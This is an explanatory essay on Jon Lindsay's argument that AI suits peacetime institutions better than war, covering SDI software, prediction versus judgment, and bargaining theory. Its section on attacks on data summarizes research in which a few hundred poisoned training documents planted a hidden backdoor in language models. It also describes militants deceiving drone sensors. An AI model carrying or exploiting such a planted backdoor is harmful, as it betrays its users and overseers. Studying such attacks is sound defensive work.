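# Jon Lindsay's "War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus" and the limits of military automation

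## What does the essay argue, and why does it begin with a missile defense project of the 1980s?

In his essay *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, published in the Texas National Security Review in November 2023, the political scientist Jon R. Lindsay argues that it is a mistake to assume the automation of war will follow the automation of office work. Many people assumed this at the time. ChatGPT was about a year old, commercial AI was improving fast, and the United States and China were paying for studies and prototypes of military AI.

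Lindsay calls AI "an economic product of peace." He argues that it does well in business because businesses have plenty of orderly data and broadly agree on what they want. Stable institutions provide these conditions, which war tends to destroy. He therefore expects AI to disappoint in combat and to be most useful to armies in office-like work such as logistics, personnel and administration. Armies that rely on it will, he thinks, become more complicated and need people more than before. He also expects governments to find it especially useful for repression, and perhaps for espionage, sabotage and disinformation short of open war, because all of these take place inside working societies, which supply the data.

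Lindsay teaches at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He has a master's degree in computer science from Stanford and a doctorate in political science, and he served in the US Navy, including a deployment in Iraq. His 2020 book, *Information Technology and Military Power*, contained an early form of the essay's argument. According to Grossman in *Book Review*, the book's main idea is that military information systems work best when a well-defined problem meets a well-organized routine. The Royal Air Force had both in 1940, when it had to defend one island against bombers and ran a central system for sorting reports about them. Performance drops when the problem changes but the routine does not, and an enemy has every reason to change the problem.

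### Bread, butter and umbrellas

The economics in the essay comes from Lindsay's work with the economist Avi Goldfarb. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) treat machine learning as a cheap way to make predictions. They use "prediction" in the statistical sense of filling in missing information from the information at hand. This includes forecasting rain, recognizing a tank in a photograph, translating a sentence and generating a paragraph of text.

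A decision has four parts: data, prediction, judgment and action. Officers know a similar cycle as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Judgment means deciding which outcomes matter and how much. In Lindsay's example, a forecasting program can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet and how much you mind carrying it. Somebody has to supply those preferences to the program.

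Economists call a new product a substitute if it replaces something older, and a complement if it becomes more valuable when something else gets cheaper. If a baker starts selling cheaper bread, people buy more butter and jam. The car was a substitute for the horse, but it needed roads, repair shops, filling stations and dealers before it could do the horse's job. When prediction gets cheaper, its complements are data and judgment. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, concluded that heavier military use of AI would make people in war more important. Their 2020 paper sorts military work by these two complements:

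| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear judgment | Machines have the advantage: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People have the advantage: strategy, command |

The 2023 essay adds the argument that good data and settled judgments come from institutions, meaning the rules, standards, organizations and shared expectations that let people cooperate reliably. A database is useful only if many people record the same things in the same way, and a company can automate a choice only after its managers have agreed on what they want. Lindsay contrasts institutions with anarchy, which in international relations means the absence of any authority above states that could enforce agreements. Commercial AI developed alongside institutions, but war breaks out where they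 are weak. He examines eight conditions that favor machine learning and finds that war complicates all of them.

The argument's weakness is that easier prediction raises the value of human judgment only while machines cannot supply the judgment too. If they can, they could replace people, as cars replaced horses. In 2023 Lindsay set aside artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do the whole range of human mental work, as science fiction. Readers in late 2026 have more reason to question that than his first readers had.

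### Why the films mislead

Lindsay uses "the myth of substitution" to describe the common view that military AI means a robot taking over a human job while everything around the job stays the same. He traces much of the public's view to Cold War films. In *Doctor Strangelove*, *WarGames* and *The Terminator*, people give a machine the power to start a nuclear war, and a misunderstanding, a careless hacker or the machine's own malice leads to catastrophe or near-catastrophe. The droids in *Star Wars* are lovable. In all of these films, the machine takes a human role already fully developed, and the only uncertainty is whether it will behave well.

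Lindsay objects that the films leave out the complements, meaning the people who collect the data, fix the software and argue over what the machine is for. He also objects that they assume war stays the same. A swarm of AI drones might well destroy a present-day infantry company, just as a machine gun would have mown down Greek spearmen. But a society that can make machine guns seldom fights people who still carry spears. Lindsay grants exceptions, such as Cortés in Mexico and the battle of Omdurman, but normally the other side adapts or starts fighting over something else.

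"Myth" is a strong word for a process that Lindsay agrees is partly under way. He mentions loitering munitions and armed drones already in use, and accepts that armies can automate some tactical jobs, including some decisions to fire. He rejects the belief that an army can automate one part at a time and leave the rest unchanged.

### Parnas and the other Star Wars

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete." The resulting research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was soon nicknamed Star Wars. Its planners imagined a computer-controlled network of sensors and weapons, many of them in space. The computers would have to detect a Soviet launch, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target and check whether the shot had worked, all faster than people could make decisions.

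Arms control specialists assumed that engineers could build such a machine and worried that it might escalate a crisis by itself. Lindsay goes back to SDI because he sees the same assumption in today's arguments about autonomous weapons, and because one insider rejected it.

David Parnas, a professor of computer science at the University of Victoria in British Columbia, had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years. Parnas (1988) recalls in *SDI* that the SDI office invited him in May 1985 to join a panel on the computing problems. The panel had nine members and paid $1,000 a day, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). He resigned on 28 June. That December he told a congressional committee that the country could not trust the software, as Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*.

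Parnas had sent eight short essays with his resignation letter, and they appeared together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). In them he contrasts software with older kinds of engineering. In a system that obeys continuous mathematics, a small change in input makes a small change in output, so an engineer can test some cases and trust the ones in between. Software has an enormous number of separate states, and a small change in input can make a large change in output. Programmers therefore rely on trial and error, releasing a program and fixing what breaks until it works well enough to use. Parnas's case against SDI is largely that its software could never go through this process.

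First, nobody could write down the requirements. Fire-control software contains assumptions about how its targets move, how often to sample the sensors, and which signals to discard as noise. The Americans could not be certain about Soviet warheads before the battle, and they knew even less about Soviet decoys. No one had built a similar system from which they could learn the requirements.

Even if the designers guessed right, the Soviets could change their missiles or decoys on the day of an attack, and the program would then probably contain "subtle but fatal errors." The Soviets could also disable part of the network, so the designers could not know in advance which computers, sensors and communication links would still be working.

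Testing would not catch the errors. Even a minor change to a military aircraft's software goes through ground tests and then flight tests that come close to battle conditions, and bugs still turn up in combat. No test could come that close to the conditions of a full nuclear attack.

There would also be no time to repair the software during an SDI war, which would last 30 to 90 minutes. Parnas had seen that military programs became dependable through repairs made in the field. The Navy flew programmers out to ships by helicopter, and soldiers in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers.

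Parnas did not expect better software methods to solve the problem. He had been rebuilding a Navy program by the best academic principles since 1977. He had expected the job to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. Mathematical proofs of correctness then covered programs of well under 500 lines. Longer proofs would not have helped much, because a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, and nobody had a trustworthy specification for the missile defense system. Parnas wrote that he could not do the job even with unlimited resources, and that he did not expect twenty years of research to change that.

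Lindsay thinks the forecast of twenty years was too modest, given how hard missile defense still is. But the forecast was never properly tested, because SDI was a research program and nobody built the full system. Its end therefore does not prove that software would have made it fail. Computer scientists also disagreed at the time. Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* lists a report on a 1985 debate at MIT in which four prominent computer scientists discussed SDI's computing requirements.

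### From hand-written rules to machine learning

The obvious objection to Lindsay is that the kind of AI Parnas had in mind is obsolete. Parnas mainly criticized rule-based programming, in which engineers interview human experts, turn their rules of thumb into code and add another rule each time the program fails. He found such programs patchy and hard to predict. He also doubted that any human expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight, so the engineers working on SDI would have had nobody to interview.

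Machine learning fits a statistical model to examples instead of relying on interviews with experts, and it can find patterns that no expert could put into words. This answers much of Parnas's objection, and Lindsay concedes that the newer methods look less brittle.

But now the examples have to be right in advance. If the enemy keeps a decoy secret until launch, programmers can't write a rule for it or include it in a training set. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) describes a small example of this problem. Developers trained an experimental target-recognition program on data from one sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about a quarter of the time and reported 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers. The test dates from 2021 or earlier, and a current model with broader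 training might do far better. Still, the false confidence raises the same problem Parnas saw in rule-based programs, which is that users can't tell when the program is about to fail.

His remarks on "automatic programming" also still apply. Language models now write working code from a plain description, which is much more than Parnas expected, but somebody still has to supply the description, and he thought nobody could write a trustworthy one for SDI.

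Lindsay argues that the obstacle was political as well as technical. Software works, he says, when its developers, its users and the people who maintain everything around it cooperate. It fails when a competitor exploits that cooperation in a way they did not expect, and new algorithms do not remove such competitors.

This is Lindsay's reading, and Parnas might not have welcomed it. Parnas wrote that his conclusions were "not based on political or policy judgments" and that he had never objected to defense work as such. The two men partly mean different things by "political". Parnas meant that he was taking no side on defense policy, while Lindsay means that any program contains assumptions about who will help and who will fight. An enemy who swaps decoys on the morning of the attack is political in Lindsay's sense, but the point about software having too many states is not, because it would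 apply just as well to a payroll system.

So the answer works against the claim that better algorithms will eliminate the problem, but much less well against the claim that they will reduce it. Engineers can measure how well a trained system handles a decoy it has never seen, and the anarchy of international politics does not determine the result.

SDI is also about the hardest case for automation that Lindsay could have picked. A nuclear attack comes once and is over within 90 minutes, whereas a drone program in a long war gets a realistic test every day and a chance of repair every night. Parnas credited this process with making software reliable. A shield against nuclear missiles also has to be nearly perfect, while a cheap drone that often misses may still be worth its price. Of the four objections, the absence of tests and the lack of time for repairs apply mostly to missile defense.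 Lindsay's case has to rest on the other two, the unknown requirements and the enemy who can change them, which apply to war in general.

### Who gains from optimism

The last of Parnas's essays is about money. People kept telling him they knew the software was impossible but wanted the project to continue because it might pay for some good research. He wrote that nobody on the panel had built battle-management software and that every member stood to profit if the program continued.

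Lindsay believes the same pressures now apply to AI, perhaps more strongly. Military services and contractors benefit from overstating what AI can do and understating the human labor it needs. A few firms and offices get the rewards, while the risks are spread thinly over everyone else. Most policymakers cannot check the claims, which films about robot wars help to sell.

Herb Lin, a Stanford scholar and former House Armed Services Committee staffer, gives a fuller account that draws on Lindsay's 2020 book. His article collects promises made about military technology. Officials and contractors called the electromagnetic rail gun revolutionary, but the Navy cancelled it in 2021 after fifteen years and about $500 million. The director of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) said the country could do "just about anything, technically," once it made up its mind to. SDI spent tens of billions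 of dollars, but no defensive weapon entered service as a result.

Lin finds several causes. People hold evidence they dislike to a stricter standard, asking "Must I believe this?" rather than "Can I believe this?" American military culture prizes a can-do attitude, so an engineer who brings up the laws of physics sounds like a defeatist. A program manager's first concern is the program's survival, which discourages candor. As Lin said in the Texas National Security Review's podcast *New Tech, Old Traps* (2026), "Nobody gets praised by his boss for revealing problems." Lin calls the result strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate distortion of forecasts to win approval or funds, which outsiders usually cannot tell from sincere hope.

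Lin distinguishes AI from weapons such as the rail gun. A rail gun does damage, while AI is closer to the assembly line or the shipping container, a way of organizing things that already exist. It can also change faster because nobody has to build new hardware. Lin therefore wants people to judge AI case by case, and he gives examples of both failure and success. The failures include a security system that a squad of marines got past by hiding under cardboard boxes and turning somersaults. The successes include a program that predicts repairs across more than 3,000 aircraft and another that searches Pentagon policy documents, which is the office-like work that Lindsay would expect to go well. Two others, a radar warning receiver for fighter aircraft and software that helps satellites detect missile launches, are much closer to combat. The evidence for the satellite software is an announcement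 by its maker with "revolutionary" in the headline.

Sellers have incentives to exaggerate, which is a reason to discount what they say. But those incentives don't show whether a given system works, because good technologies have eager salesmen too. Here Lin disagrees with Lindsay, who expects the future of military AI to look much like its past. Lin relies on Amara's Law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. His example is GPS. In 1977 government auditors complained that its future users had never formally established a need for it, and as late as the 1991 Gulf War a portable receiver weighed eight kilograms and was hard to use. The US military now worries that it depends too much on GPS.

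## Why would war deprive AI of what makes it work in business?

Lin's advice to judge military AI case by case leaves open why one system should succeed and another fail. Lindsay's answer takes four steps:

1. AI works well when it has good data and when people are clear about what they want from it.
2. In business, institutions supply both.
3. War breaks out where institutions are weak, and fighting damages them further.
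4. War is therefore a poor setting for AI.

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay uses a ride-sharing company as an example. The company can automate route-finding and billing because it has standardized maps and records of many earlier trips. Its managers have also decided what they want, so its engineers can write the rules in advance. Much of what the company needs comes from outside it. Cities name the streets, banks honor the payments, and passengers give their real destination because they want to get there.

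The same program might send supply trucks near a front line toward a bridge that was on yesterday's map but is now gone. The enemy might jam the satellite signal or feed in false road reports to misdirect the trucks. Even the fastest route may be wrong if the commander wants to hide where the trucks are going.

In Lindsay's account of ride-sharing, the driver still handles safety and steers through crowded streets. But Lindsay also lists replacing taxi drivers among AI's business uses, so the human share of this job was already shrinking when he wrote.

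The four steps also leave out the institutions within each army. War lacks institutions that stand above both sides, such as courts and police, but each army has its own supply codes, report formats and chain of command, which can also produce data and settle aims. Lindsay accepts this and bases his forecast of where military AI will work on it.

### Uncertain, not merely risky

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. A life insurer faces risk. It does not know which customers will die this year, but it knows that age and smoking matter and can estimate the effect of each. Lindsay thinks combat involves uncertainty because commanders often do not know which facts matter. An analyst may count every enemy tank correctly and still misjudge the war if the result depends on whether the crews are willing to fight. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in The National Interest's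 *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* that almost everyone overestimated Russia in 2022, even with the best data available.

But people suffer from this uncertainty too. Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, made this argument in September 2024 in the first of War Room's three *Meat Versus Machines* essays. They borrow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's three conditions for trusting an expert's intuition: a predictable environment, repeated practice in it, and quick, clear feedback. Wars seldom offer these, and an officer who makes a bad decision may be killed before learning from it. Hill and Gerras also cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found that crude statistical formulas matched or beat clinicians' predictions.

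So Lindsay has to show that war impairs the performance of machines more than that of people, not just that war is hard to predict.

Meehl's evidence doesn't settle that comparison. His formulas used facts that people had already chosen to record about many patients, which is closer to risk in Knight's sense. If nobody knows what to record, a formula has no inputs, but a person may still notice that something is odd. Whether a general-purpose language model can notice it too is a newer question.

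### Whose aims?

Judgment is also difficult in war because people on the same side disagree. Military services quarrel over doctrine, political factions over war aims and the terms for negotiation, and interest groups over which targets are legitimate. If the air force wants to bomb a power station that the diplomats want intact for the peace talks, a program can estimate how long repairs would take, but no amount of data can determine how to weigh the length of the outage against the talks.

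Companies have disputes too, but they share profit as a measure of success, and a chief executive can usually settle the argument. Military commanders can do the same for small decisions. Everyone in an air defense crew wants to stop the incoming missile. Lindsay grants that AI might excel at tactical combat if the fighting can be treated as a game of destroying more of the enemy's forces and losing fewer of one's own. His point about disputed aims therefore applies far more to a war cabinet than to that crew.

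### The eight conditions

*What can machine learning do?* (Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, 2017), by an economist and a computer scientist, sets out the eight conditions that Lindsay uses as a finer test. War complicates some of them more than others.

| Condition | Lindsay's verdict for war, 2023 | How it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs are well defined | Rarely true; hundreds of factors interact | Less of a limit, since models accept free text, images and sound |
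| Large digital data sets exist, or people can create them | Every war is unusual; exercises cover only some tactical tasks | Partly eased, since models can learn from a few examples; hidden enemy equipment remains a gap |
| Goals and feedback are clear | Goals are vague, disputed and changing, so armies measure their own performance | Still a serious limit above the tactical level |
| The task needs no long reasoning from common sense or wide knowledge | Command depends on both | Largely overtaken |
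| Nobody needs a detailed explanation | Commanders want reasons, and courts martial may want them later | Models explain themselves on request, but the explanation may not match what produced the answer |
| People can tolerate errors | Easier to meet, except in cases such as nuclear operations or hostage rescue | Little changed |
| What the program learns does not change quickly | War changes constantly, and AI may speed it up | Depends on whether new data arrives faster than the enemy adapts |
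| The task needs no dexterity or mobility | War is physical, and equipment keeps breaking | Drones avoid part of the problem; repairs and ground combat do not |

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell wrote their list for the methods dominant in 2017, above all supervised learning, in which a program trains on examples labeled with the right answer. They expected other methods to suit other tasks. Lindsay was applying a six-year-old list, and some of it is now out of date.

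Lindsay's condition about errors weakens his argument. Bombs miss, civilians die, and most commanders accept some of this as part of fighting. A taxi company with a comparable record would soon lose its license. In this respect, a program that often fails is more acceptable in war than in business. Lindsay replies that deciding how much error to accept is itself a matter of judgment. That is true, but commanders make that judgment, and they may accept a lot of error.

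Lindsay's verdict on change also needs correcting. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell argue that the speed at which a problem changes matters only relative to the speed at which new training data arrives. Spammers, for example, are intelligent opponents who keep changing their methods, but spam filters keep up well because new emails arrive faster than spam changes. A clever enemy therefore doesn't by itself make machine learning fail. A drone force in a long war may have a similar stream of examples, but they are harder to label. Email users label spam for free when they click "report spam", whereas an army may never learn whether the truck it destroyed was carrying shells or flour.

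### Where routine survives

Lindsay thinks war retains some order. "Anarchy is not absolute," he writes, and even in the world wars the enemies observed some limits. Armies also run on doctrine, which breaks complicated operations into steps and templates. He therefore predicts that the more institutionalized a military task is, the better the chance of automating it. The best candidates are logistics, personnel, administration, recruitment, medicine, civil affairs, intelligence analysis and operations research, the mathematical study of how to use forces efficiently. All of these have civilian counterparts, and standards and procedures protect them from the disruption of battle.

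Even there, Lindsay expects full automation to be rare. He borrows a comparison from the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who wrote that war is less like a field of wheat, which one can simply mow, than like a stand of mature trees, where one must use the axe differently on each tree.

The prediction is about tasks, not whole jobs or armies. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell found the same in civilian work, where a program could learn to sort a lawyer's documents but would struggle to interview the witnesses. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) take this further by examining military systems ranging from target recommendation and drone swarms to supply and paperwork. They argue that a criticism of one kind of system often does not apply to another. An officer may trust a recommended target too readily, but that is no reason to distrust a program that schedules truck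 repairs. They want people to drop the word "AI" from such debates wherever possible. Lindsay also doubts that "military AI" is a coherent category, which fits awkwardly with his advice to prepare for disappointment with AI in general.

Lindsay's predictor is useful only if someone can measure institutionalization before the software is deployed. Otherwise, people can explain any result afterward by calling the task orderly or disorderly. The eight conditions help because people can score a task against them in advance. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell scored civilian occupations this way, using a longer list of 21 questions.

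A quicker method is to use the grid of data and judgment that Goldfarb and Lindsay published in 2020. They count judgment as clear when people can say in advance which action should follow each prediction. Some medical diagnoses lead directly to a standard treatment, but treatment for conditions such as diabetes and depression depends a good deal on the patient's circumstances, so a doctor still has to decide. The three military tasks below are illustrations that do not come from their paper.

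| Task | Data | Judgment | Place in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting when trucks will need new brakes | Plentiful: years of repair records | Clear: replace them before they fail | Machines have the advantage |
| Recognizing a missile launcher the enemy first used this week | Sparse: a few blurred images | Clear: the commander wants every launcher destroyed | Automation is risky |
| Choosing which of 10,000 intercepted calls to translate first | Plentiful | Difficult: it depends on what the commander fears most | People and machines work together |

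A task can become more or less suitable for AI during a war. If an army's trucks leave paved roads for shelled tracks, their old repair records no longer reflect how they wear, and automatic repair forecasts become risky. After some months of fighting, the army may have thousands of images of a new enemy launcher, and recognizing it may become a good job for a machine. The enemy can then disguise the launcher, making the task unsuitable for a machine again.

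Lindsay's 2023 essay lists intelligence analysis among the most promising areas for automation, while the 2020 grid assigns intelligence to people and machines together. The two are consistent if machines do the sorting and analysts decide what to look for. Both leave strategy and command to people.

### What newer models can do

In 2023, Lindsay dismissed artificial general intelligence and also considered long reasoning and common sense to be beyond machine learning. The evidence on the second point has changed, because AI has since contributed to work that requires long chains of reasoning. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) described how one engineer supervising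 the AI model Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days.

Mathematics and software provide clear feedback, which war lacks. A computer can check a proof, and tests can show whether a program runs. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had already made an exception for chess and Go because a computer can play millions of perfectly simulated games and determine who won each one. The new results therefore remove one of Lindsay's eight obstacles, but not the one about clear goals and feedback.

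Forecasting is a harder case for Lindsay's argument, because nobody can simulate next month's news. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won before, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, September 2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on a separate set of questions. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead had been 20 points in spring 2025.

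Lindsay wrote that the unpredictability of war "does not bode well for prediction machines." It now looks just as bad for human forecasters. But whoever writes the questions for a forecasting contest has already decided what is worth asking, which in Knight's terms removes part of the uncertainty before the contest starts. The forecasters also don't face an enemy who plants false evidence.

Military trials have gone less well. Military Strategy Magazine reported that language models were unreliable at calculation, geographic reasoning and long-term memory in US Army War College experiments with the staff of a theater army, which runs land forces across a whole region. Newer models may have overcome much of this. The US Army War College's *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight* recommends war games as a way to find out.

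### Skill and stakes

Lindsay could answer that none of this concerns judgment as he defines it, which requires preferences and something at stake. A machine may forecast very well without caring what happens. A government with a better estimate of how many soldiers it will lose in an attack must still decide whether the town is worth it. Goldfarb and Lindsay made this argument in The National Interest in 2022, writing that questions about war aims, resolve and tolerance for risk are questions of value: "Only humans can provide the answers."

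The answer is sound within limits, but Lindsay does not use this definition consistently. When he discusses long reasoning, he describes a commander's judgment as intuitive and even creative, and says it grows through experience of war and the study of history. Judgment of this kind is a skill that machines may acquire. An article in War on the Rocks predicts that they will, and that advanced AI will form far better strategic judgments than people do in some complex fields.

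If judgment means only preferences, people are still needed, but perhaps very few of them. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020 that when people can specify their judgment in advance, one decision at the top can govern many cases below. They thought most military situations were too varied for that. A model that can apply a general order to a situation nobody foresaw, as a good lieutenant does, would make it possible much more often. The economic theory behind their work has a similar qualification. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb found in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* that prediction and judgment are complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult," and that in complex settings much depends on whether better prediction makes automatic decisions possible.

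A program can also learn to predict preferences. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell describe a "learning apprentice," which assists a worker and uses each of the worker's decisions as a training example. After a rainy year, such a program could predict whether you would want your umbrella without your input, though the preference would still be yours. A model trained on a general's choices between plans could similarly propose the next plan. But it would also reproduce the general's mistakes, and it would have little relevant data when the general had never faced a similar choice.

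The problem is harder when models recommend aims and priorities. A list that ranks holding the port above evacuating the city contains a value judgment, and its reader may not know whether that judgment came from the commander, the developers or something in the training data. An article from CSIS, a Washington research institute, predicts that the line between machine prediction and human judgment will blur for similar reasons. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* likewise describes AI as pushing parts of judgment "deeper into the system." Lindsay's answer therefore holds as a claim about whose preferences should count, but it is much weaker as a forecast of whose preferences will count.

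In *Beyond Belief*, the last of their essays, Hill and Gerras (2024) object to mixing up these two claims and write of a "vast gulf" between "we should not do it" and "we cannot do it." They suspect that many people who say machines cannot make decisions in war really mean that machines should not. They would test AI against the best human experts in simulated battles, and would accept failure only after a long and very expensive effort. Their demand for a test is reasonable, but they also call it inevitable that AI will surpass human decision-making in war, which is as untested as the belief they attack. A simulated battle also contains its designers' assumptions about the enemy, so a win there would not prove as much as they hope.

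Hill and Gerras are more convincing about how pressure affects human judgment. Their second essay compares officers who must approve a machine's recommendations to Lucy in the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, who hides the chocolates she has no time to wrap as they pass on a factory conveyor belt. Overloaded officers will approve recommendations in batches, defer to the machine or change its settings without permission. The machine's recommendations will in effect become the decisions, although officers will still sign them.

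Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, extend the problem to the decision to go to war, where people have the clearest advantage according to the 2020 grid. They agree with Lindsay that language models only imitate judgment. Part of their case is that these models merely predict the next symbol, but that is weak evidence about the quality of the results, since a checked proof is correct however a machine arrived at it. Their main worry, which doesn't depend on this argument, is that leaders will mistake fluent advice for careful thought and hand over responsibility for the decision.

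Erskine and Miller consider the direct use of AI in such decisions "imminent and inevitable," though they admit this is still speculation. Intelligence agencies already use AI, governments fear falling behind their rivals, and technology companies now sell their models for defense work. A war might also start without any leader choosing it, for example if an automated system answered a cyberattack or if two sides' underwater drones provoked each other. None of this requires the software to be good at strategy, so governments may use AI even where Lindsay predicts it will perform badly.

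In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller point out that such promises do not keep AI out of the intelligence and advice a president would rely on when deciding.

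## What does Lindsay expect AI to do to conflict?

The later part of *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* considers how armies and their enemies will have to adjust if governments adopt AI even for work it does badly. Lindsay expects armies to need people more, and AI to suit repression better than battle. He also expects enemies to attack the data and judgment that the machines depend on, and to learn little from the use of robots about how much their owners are willing to suffer. He introduces these forecasts with the words "I will just speculate," and offers little evidence for them.

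### Loops within loops

People who worry about military AI often ask for a "man in the loop," meaning a person who approves each decision before the machine acts. Lindsay thinks the phrase leaves out most of the people involved, because any real software system is "a tangled mess of many loops." For example, if a program recommends targets to an artillery unit, one officer approves the recommendations, but technicians keep the drone video running, analysts relabel images when the enemy repaints its trucks, lawyers revise the list of forbidden targets, and liaison officers ask an ally for its radar data. Any of them can hold up the rest, and secrecy makes this worse because the engineer who could fix a fault may not have clearance to see the data behind it.

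Lindsay sees this as continuing a trend that began decades ago with ordinary military computing. In *The More Dismal Science*, a short paper for an economics conference, Lindsay (2024) adds a cause other than software. As weapons become deadlier, troops spread out to survive, which makes them harder to coordinate.

Lindsay expects armies to become "more reliant on people, not less," while Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, write that autonomous weapons, once built, need "remarkably less labor" to work well. Neither side gives personnel figures, and the two claims may be compatible, because an army can rely more on people without employing more of them. If a headquarters replaces forty analysts with eight specialists, its payroll shrinks, but one specialist's illness disrupts its work more than one analyst's would have. AI can also now do some of the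 repair work that Lindsay reserves for people, such as rewriting large programs under one engineer's supervision. His forecast that complexity will grow therefore looks safer than any forecast that staffs will grow.

### Attacks on data and judgment

An army that relies on AI gives its enemies a reason to corrupt the data. They can plant false examples in a model's training data, fool its sensors, or move the fighting to a place or kind of target it wasn't trained on.

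Surprisingly few false examples can corrupt a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) added 250 doctored documents to the training text of language models of several sizes. This planted a hidden fault in all of them, although the largest learned from more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those models were far smaller than today's leading ones, and an enemy would find it harder to reach an army's sealed records than text on the public internet.

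Fooling sensors is an older practice. Walsh (2018), in *Is Technology the Answer?*, describes captured documents in which Al Qaeda-linked militants in Mali suggested avoiding drones by moving often, hiding under thick trees and sending out electronic signals to draw the aircraft elsewhere. Walsh adds that bad data can also come from one's own side, since informants may have personal reasons to name the wrong man as an insurgent and a host government may try to steer strikes toward its own enemies.

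Militants who hide by keeping on the move and giving up their phones find it harder to plan attacks, so a surveillance system may help its owner even when it finds nobody.

Attacks on judgment are harder to fix with better software. Suppose the enemy starts parking rocket launchers in school playgrounds. The program may recognize every launcher, but commanders have to decide whether to fire at them, and perhaps whether to switch the program off. Lindsay expects enemies to look for dilemmas like this. But guerrillas hid among civilians long before AI, so it would be hard to show how much AI adds to the practice.

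### The price of a deal

Lindsay bases his prediction about resolve, or how much a side is willing to suffer to get its way, on a theory that treats war as failed bargaining. War destroys lives and wealth, so two sides that could foresee the result would both be better off agreeing to it without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon set out this reasoning in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

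Suppose countries A and B both want a territory worth 1. If they fight, A has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A, so A will accept any peaceful share larger than that. Fighting is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, so B will let A have anything up to 0.7. Both sides prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to a war. In general, the range of possible deals runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B, where *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*A and *c*B are the two sides' costs. This holds if the sides can divide the territory and neither likes gambling for its own sake.

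In his 2024 paper, Lindsay considers how AI would affect such a bargain. The effect depends on which number AI changes. The figures below are illustrative.

| What AI changes | A's chance of winning | Cost to A | Cost to B | Deals both prefer to war (A's share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| Both sides fight cheaply | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.58 to 0.62 |
| Only A fights cheaply | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.58 to 0.70 |
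| A fights cheaply and hurts B more | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.58 to 0.90 |
| A becomes more likely to win | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

When fighting costs both sides little, there is still a deal that both would prefer to war, but a small misjudgment can keep them from reaching it. Suppose A has a 60 percent chance of winning, but B believes it is 50 percent. If fighting costs each side 0.1, B would concede up to 0.6 and A would accept anything above 0.5, so they can still agree. If it costs each side 0.02, B would concede at most 0.52 while A would demand at least 0.58, so they fight. Fearon likewise suggests that misjudgments may be harder to overcome when the range of acceptable deals is narrow.

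A stronger state can win concessions without a war, but only if its rival knows about its strength. Military AI often depends on speed and surprise, so showing the rival what it can do would make it less effective. Japan had this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. The Russians were almost certain they would win, whereas the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50% chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians without giving away how it planned to fight.

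AI may also raise the value of what the two sides are fighting over. Lindsay suggests, for example, that Taiwan's chip factories could make the island matter more to the United States. Fearon measures the losses from war relative to the value of the prize, so a more valuable Taiwan would affect the bargain in the same way as smaller losses, even if just as many people died.

In the 2023 essay, Lindsay expects longer conflicts and more suffering for civilians. He is more cautious in 2024, concluding that AI's effect on national security is "profoundly indeterminant."

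### Who is willing to suffer?

The 2023 forecast depends on the enemy being unsure whether a government will accept casualties. A government that sends soldiers shows that it accepts some deaths. If it sends robots, the enemy can't tell whether it chose them because they fight best or because it fears casualties. Lindsay writes that using automated forces reveals "less than nothing" about a side's willingness to die. The enemy may then try to find out by killing civilians, spreading the war to places without robots, or prolonging it.

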